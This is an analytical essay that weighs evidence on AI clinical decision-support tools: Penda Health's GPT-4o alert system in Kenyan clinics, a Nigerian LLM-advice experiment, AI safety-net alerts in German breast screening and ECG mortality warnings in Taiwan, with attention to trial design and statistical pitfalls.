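The program runs inside the electronic medical record where Penda's clinicians type their notes. Most of them are clinical officers, who study for three years and then see patients on their own. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and moves to another, the program sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

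| Colour | What appears | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | A pop-up window | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged. The green tick shows that no alert is coming, so clinicians don't have to wait for one.

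Penda also took several attempts to get the timing of the checks right. Korom and colleagues explain that Penda first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field. This started a check of the clinician's half-written entry, which often produced another red alert.

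Some alerts are easy to verify. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed clear signs of anaemia, although the clinician had recorded only bacterial tonsillitis. After the alert, the clinician looked again at the results already in the record and added a diagnosis of iron-deficiency anaemia. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought had a cold. A yellow alert advised her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

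OpenAI calls the program a safety net that "activates only when there might be an error", but alerts were not rare. The share of visits with a red first check fell to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who did not.

### Fewer errors in the notes

In the first study, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the alerts from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the others, the program ran without showing alerts. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups (20,589 with alerts and 18,990 without) add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. The table gives the results for the last seven weeks, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the program.

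| Type of error | Reduction with alerts (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

The two columns imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits without alerts and 29% of visits with them, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%. Alerts were frequent at Penda partly because errors, as judged by these physicians, were also frequent.

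OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians, took part in the analysis and employed several authors. The physicians did not know which clinicians had seen alerts, so they could not easily have favoured the program on purpose. But they judged only what clinicians had written down, and clinicians with alerts wrote more (about 600 characters per note by the end, compared with 490). Some apparent errors in history-taking may have been questions that a clinician asked but did not record.

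The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference between groups look smaller, so it probably did not create the reductions in the table, but it does make the absolute error rates not very reliable.

The alerts made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without them. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the alert group and 4.3% of those in the other group were not feeling better. Chance could explain this difference, and only about 39% of patients answered.

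Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including one for a death in each group. In the group without access to the alerts, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died. The program, running in shadow mode, had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but nobody saw them. In the group with access, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. Red alerts recommended giving oxygen, but early in the study alerts did not always appear on the screen, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them. It is not known whether following the alerts would have saved either patient.

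### Repairs, coaching and peer comparison

The alerts had little effect in the first month. Penda measured this by the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category was still red. That share was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts.

Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found several reasons why they ignored alerts. So many clinicians were using the language model at once that its replies slowed and arrived after the decision. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some alerts made no sense at Penda, such as prompts for a child's blood pressure, which its clinicians do not routinely measure. According to OpenAI, clinicians also ignored red alerts because they did not realise how important they were.

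From March, Penda made an organised effort to change this. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the program and gave weekly coaching. In training sessions, clinical leaders went through real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. Penda also told each clinician with access to the alerts how many of their visits ended with a red alert and how they ranked against their peers, and many were surprised by their ranking.

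The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw alerts and stayed near 40% among the others. Some of this drop came from clinicians who had learned to avoid triggering red alerts. If nearly every visit left in red had started in red, clinicians with alerts resolved about 43% of their red visits by the end (15 of every 35). Clinicians without alerts resolved between 11% and 20% of theirs, presumably because they fixed some gaps as they completed the record.

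Penda repaired the program and coached its users within a few weeks of each other, and everyone in the alert group got both, so the improvement cannot be credited to coaching alone. A trial could separate the two effects by randomly assigning coaching among clinicians who all had the repaired program.

Ranking people on a measure also encourages them to improve their score by any means. The language model reads only the record, so a clinician could turn a red alert green by adding a sentence about an examination that was hurried or never happened. The physicians' ratings are somewhat reassuring, because the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16%. But the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap, and the physicians read the same notes as the model.

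Coaching also did not work for some clinicians. The clinician at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. At the 90th percentile, where clinicians left the most visits in red, the rate began to rise again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally lost interest.

### What red and green told clinicians

The researchers could check how informative the alerts were by comparing the final colour with the physicians' ratings. The comparison covers both groups of clinicians, and each column uses the colour for its type of decision.

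| Final colour | Visits with diagnostic errors | Visits with treatment errors | Visits with errors in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

When clinicians left a red alert on a diagnosis unresolved, the physicians judged the diagnosis unacceptable 46% of the time (the alert's PPV). Diagnostic errors were more than twice as likely after red as after green, but clinicians could not safely treat a green tick as confirmation, because one in five diagnoses and one in three treatments left in green were also unacceptable. For the choice of tests, the error rate did not detectably differ between red and green.

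These figures are for alerts at the end of a visit, after clinicians had a chance to respond. If clinicians corrected the real mistakes and dismissed the false alarms, the remaining red alerts would be less accurate than the initial ones. Penda also wanted a red alert when the possible harm was severe, even if an error was not especially likely.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health, which better notes do not guarantee. The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know the assignments phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A case counted as a treatment failure if the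 patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is consistent with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

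A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan alike. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the language model cost 4 cents. But clinicians with AI Consult were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever, or to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition.

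The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit. Its planners had based the sample size on the program halving treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. With the other assumptions unchanged, a trial would need about 36,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%. In the researchers' simulations, detecting an effect on rarer events such as hospital admissions and deaths required more than 100,000 patients.

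Two features of the trial may also have reduced the difference between the groups. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the program, because they wanted to see what it achieved in routine care. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended in the same network, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult for weeks and may have kept habits they learned from it.

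### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw figures are slightly worse with AI Consult, but the adjusted figure is better. Michigan Public reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers because more patients had treatment failures with AI Consult than without it.

The likely explanation is that the two groups had different proportions of patients from each clinic. The researchers had randomised clinicians, not patients, and did not balance the groups within each clinic. The clinic in Zimmerman supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but only 9% of those in the comparison group, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%, respectively. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics will look worse even if its clinicians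 do better work.

A made-up example with two clinics shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose the program prevents a quarter of treatment failures at each clinic.

| | Patients with AI Consult | Failures | Patients without it | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 600 | 18 (3%) | 300 | 12 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 400 | 3 (0.75%) | 700 | 7 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 1,000 | 21 (2.1%) | 1,000 | 19 (1.9%) |

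The program does better at each clinic but worse overall, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis mostly compares clinicians at the same clinic, so its estimate is closer to the true effect.

Agweyu and colleagues do not publish failure rates for each clinic, so nobody outside the team can confirm that this happened. Differences between individual clinicians could have had a similar effect. The raw comparison counts every patient equally, so a few busy clinicians with many treatment failures could raise the rate for their whole group. The adjusted analysis gives such clinicians less influence.

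The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is still uncertain. The researchers also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the program. This agreement gives weaker support than it would if each clinic had been estimated separately, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

### How far expert judgement can settle the matter

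The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts. They rated 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and were neutral about the rest. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

Most of the criticism must therefore have concerned clinicians who followed at least some of the advice. Even if the panel disapproved of all 232 refusals, it must also have disapproved of at least 484 of the 768 cases in which the clinician followed the advice fully or in part. The panel apparently often thought a partial response was not enough.

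If the panel was right, clinicians wasted much of the program's value, and coaching might have led to a better result in the trial, as it seemed to in the earlier study. But there are reasons to doubt that the panel could judge this accurately.

Advice can be appropriate even when the clinician has made no mistake. For example, a recommendation to ask about other symptoms is nearly always reasonable, whether or not the answer would change anything. This may explain why the panel approved of 92% of the advice, although physicians in the earlier study found diagnostic errors in fewer than half of the visits left in red. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the others were seldom wrong.

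The panel also knew less about the patients than the clinicians did. One clinician in the earlier study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who were vomiting too much to keep pills down. That clinician had written the reason in the record, but others may not have, and their decisions would then look unjustified to a reviewer.

An experiment in Nigeria suggests that this gap in knowledge matters a great deal. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked community health workers at two clinics in Kano to write a care plan for each patient and then revise it after advice from a language model. A physician on site also examined each patient and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Three academic physicians separately rated some of the plans from the written notes alone.

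The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the advice was helpful. The academic physicians preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. After the advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that turned out negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three.

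The experiment also tested whether people filter out bad advice. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations about tests and prescriptions were as likely to move a plan away from the examining physician's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

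The program in Kano commented on every patient, so it was not a warning tool, and the health workers had a narrower role than Penda's clinical officers. The working paper had also not been peer reviewed. Still, it directly compares the two kinds of expert, and only the kind that Penda's studies relied on saw a clear benefit.

Patients' outcomes put a rough upper limit on the short-term harm from the unjustified decisions. If red alerts appeared in 35% of visits during the trial, as they had at the end of the earlier study, and clinicians responded unjustifiably to 72% of them, the AI Consult group had nearly 1,200 unjustified decisions. Only 102 of its patients had treatment failures. Even if unjustified decisions caused all of those failures, more than 90% of the decisions did no harm that the trial could detect. Some could still do harm later, for example by leaving high blood pressure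 untreated for years.

Experts reviewing clinical notes can show that a tool's advice is rarely dangerous and that clinicians often depart from it. To find out whether the clinicians should have followed the advice, researchers need independent examinations, test results or longer follow-up. Adding some deliberately wrong alerts to the review would also help show whether the experts notice errors.

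### The safety net in German breast screening

The safety net in Germany's breast screening programme, which alerts radiologists only after they have judged an examination "unsuspicious", leads to a definite diagnosis more often. The table covers the 260,739 examinations in the AI-supported group studied by Eisemann and colleagues.

| Stage | Examinations | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
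| Score above the threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert shown | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist changed the verdict | 1,077 | 48% |
| Doctors recalled the woman for more tests | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors found breast cancer | 204 | 38% |

When a radiologist accepts an alert, the case goes to a conference of at least three radiologists, and only women whose images still look suspicious come back for further tests. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the group. The software and the people who checked it had picked out a group at unusually high risk from women whom one radiologist had been ready to send home.

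The alerts added a modest amount of reading time. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither an alert nor a "normal" tag. If those medians are representative, the alerts added about 43 hours of reading in total, or 13 minutes for each cancer found. This estimate excludes conferences and further tests.

The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported software, and some used it for examinations tagged "normal" but switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 6.0 without. After a statistical correction, they were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% with AI support (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same in both groups.

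The count of 204 cancers does not depend on that correction, because each cancer was found after a verdict of "unsuspicious". The count is about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the corrected difference of 1.0. This agreement makes both figures more believable, even if the second radiologist would have caught some of the 204.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives. Of the 204 cancers, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and sometimes never becomes dangerous. This form made up 20% of all cancers in the AI-supported group. Some women may therefore have had treatment they did not need. Longer follow-up should show whether fewer cancers appear between screening appointments.

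*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* reports that computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software, looked good in experiments but in practice led to more recalls, more biopsies and longer reading times without finding more cancers. Today's software uses deep learning, a newer technique, and the safety net also gives no warning until the radiologist has decided. The German data cannot show how much each change contributed.

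### Warnings of death in Taiwan

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and a program can use it to estimate a patient's risk of dying. Lin, Liu and colleagues tested such a program in a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients in Taiwan (*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, 2024). For patients in the intervention group, physicians received a report, and also a warning message if the patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of people in an earlier reference population. About 10% of patients in the emergency department and on the wards exceeded this threshold, because hospital patients are sicker than average.

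Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group and 4.3% in the control group had died. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The benefit appeared mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), as one would expect if the warnings were responsible. High-risk patients in the intervention group also received more intensive care than those in the control group.

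The intervention group had about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. With roughly 100 warnings per 1,000 patients, that is one fewer death for every 14 warnings, if the warnings caused the whole difference. This result is surprisingly good, since few medical interventions achieve as much, but the confidence interval is also consistent with almost no benefit.

It is not clear how the warnings would have saved so many people, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established this. Among high-risk patients, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, or about 2 fewer per 100 patients. By the estimate above, total deaths fell by about 7 per 100, so most of the reduction was in deaths from other causes. The ECG score also predicted deaths from sepsis and cancer, so the warning may have alerted physicians that a patient was gravely ill without showing them why.

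According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, the trial's researchers randomised individual patients, so the same physicians treated both groups. If physicians gave more time and more intensive care beds to patients with warnings, they may have had less of both for equally sick patients without warnings. The trial would then overstate how many lives a hospital would save by using the warnings for everyone. But physicians may also have learned from the warnings to recognise high-risk patients in the control group, which would hide some of the benefit. Several of the researchers could profit from sales of the program outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

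Later evidence has neither repeated nor refuted the finding. When the trial appeared, Topol wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published by then had reducing deaths as its main goal. The systematic review found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its main result. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, another review, concludes that ECG programs help doctors find more heart disease and lead to more tests and treatment, but have only modestly improved outcomes such as deaths.

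One related trial found no benefit of this kind. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested a program that uses the ECG to detect a heart that pumps out too little blood with each beat. Doctors usually confirm this with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Among hospital patients, 17.1% had a scan when doctors received the program's results and 17.3% had one when they did not. Death rates were also nearly equal, at 4.3% and 4.5%. Doctors do not seem to have ordered more scans because of the program, so it had little chance to help patients.

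### Why the results might differ

The trials do not show that only the ECG warnings worked. The estimated reduction was 17% for the ECG warnings in Taiwan and 23% for AI Consult in Kenya, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The Taiwanese trial could detect a smaller effect because it recorded about 600 deaths, compared with 196 treatment failures in the Kenyan trial.

The tools do differ in ways that should affect how useful their warnings are.

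| | AI Consult | German safety net | ECG warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a warning occurs | First check red in 35% to 50% of visits | Alert in 0.9% of examinations | About 10% of patients |
| How the operator can check it | Reread the record or examine the patient | Look again at a marked region | Examine the patient, but nobody can confirm the prediction itself |
| What happens next | Depends on the problem | Conference, then further tests | Closer monitoring or intensive care |
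| Best evidence so far | Better notes, no clear change in outcomes | 204 more cancers found | Fewer deaths in one trial |

Rarity should help, because an operator who seldom sees a warning has time to consider each one properly. A radiologist can easily spare an extra minute once in 117 examinations. A clinical officer who sees five or six patients an hour, as Njeri's team sometimes does, might get two or three red alerts in that hour. But rarity alone cannot explain the results. The ECG warnings were about 11 times as frequent as the safety net's alerts, yet only the ECG warnings have evidence of lives saved. Clinicians using older drug-ordering systems also overrode some rare warnings that deserved a response.

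The safety net differs more clearly in **verifiability**. Its alert flags a single finding in one place in an image, and the radiologist can examine that place at once. Red alerts at Penda vary much more in how easy they are to check. A clinician can confirm in seconds that a blood test shows anaemia, but might need a long conversation to find out whether an illness has another cause.

The ECG warning is the hardest of the three to verify because it predicts a patient's death within 90 days. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for mortality and cardiovascular risk estimation*, Sau, Pastika and colleagues (2024) criticise existing programs of this kind because they neither give doctors anything to act on for an individual patient nor explain their predictions. If the Taiwanese result is right, a warning can be useful without either. A physician can respond by visiting the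 patient sooner and ordering closer monitoring, which are sensible precautions against many dangers and do little harm if the warning is false.

Whether staff can act on a warning may matter most. In Germany, an accepted alert leads automatically to a conference, and women who need further tests are invited back. The EAGLE trial in the United States used a similar approach to screen for weak hearts. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* explains that doctors received an email only when the ECG result was positive. The email suggested an echocardiogram, and doctors who neither ordered one nor gave a reason for not doing so received a reminder. The warnings were uncommon enough to need no regular attention, and the echocardiogram could confirm or refute them.

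In an English trial described in the cardiovascular review, Hill and colleagues used a program to choose people for tests for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but not everyone chosen took them. Among all high-risk people in the program's group, 5.6% were diagnosed with this or a related condition, compared with 4.9% under usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who took the tests, the figure was 9.4%. People who agree to tests may differ from those who don't, so the program may explain only part of the higher figure.

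At Penda, even a correct alert could often do little to improve a patient's health within two weeks. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, who points out that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves. A better treatment plan changes little for a patient with a cold, but it could help much more when a tumour has been missed or a patient is dying.

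These explanations are guesses, because the tools they are based on also differ in their users, patients and measures of success. Penda could test one explanation directly by showing half of its clinicians a red pop-up only for the most serious tenth of the problems that now trigger one, and a yellow bell for the rest. If those clinicians corrected the most serious problems more often than the other half did, frequent alerts would be part of the reason that clinicians ignored so much good advice.
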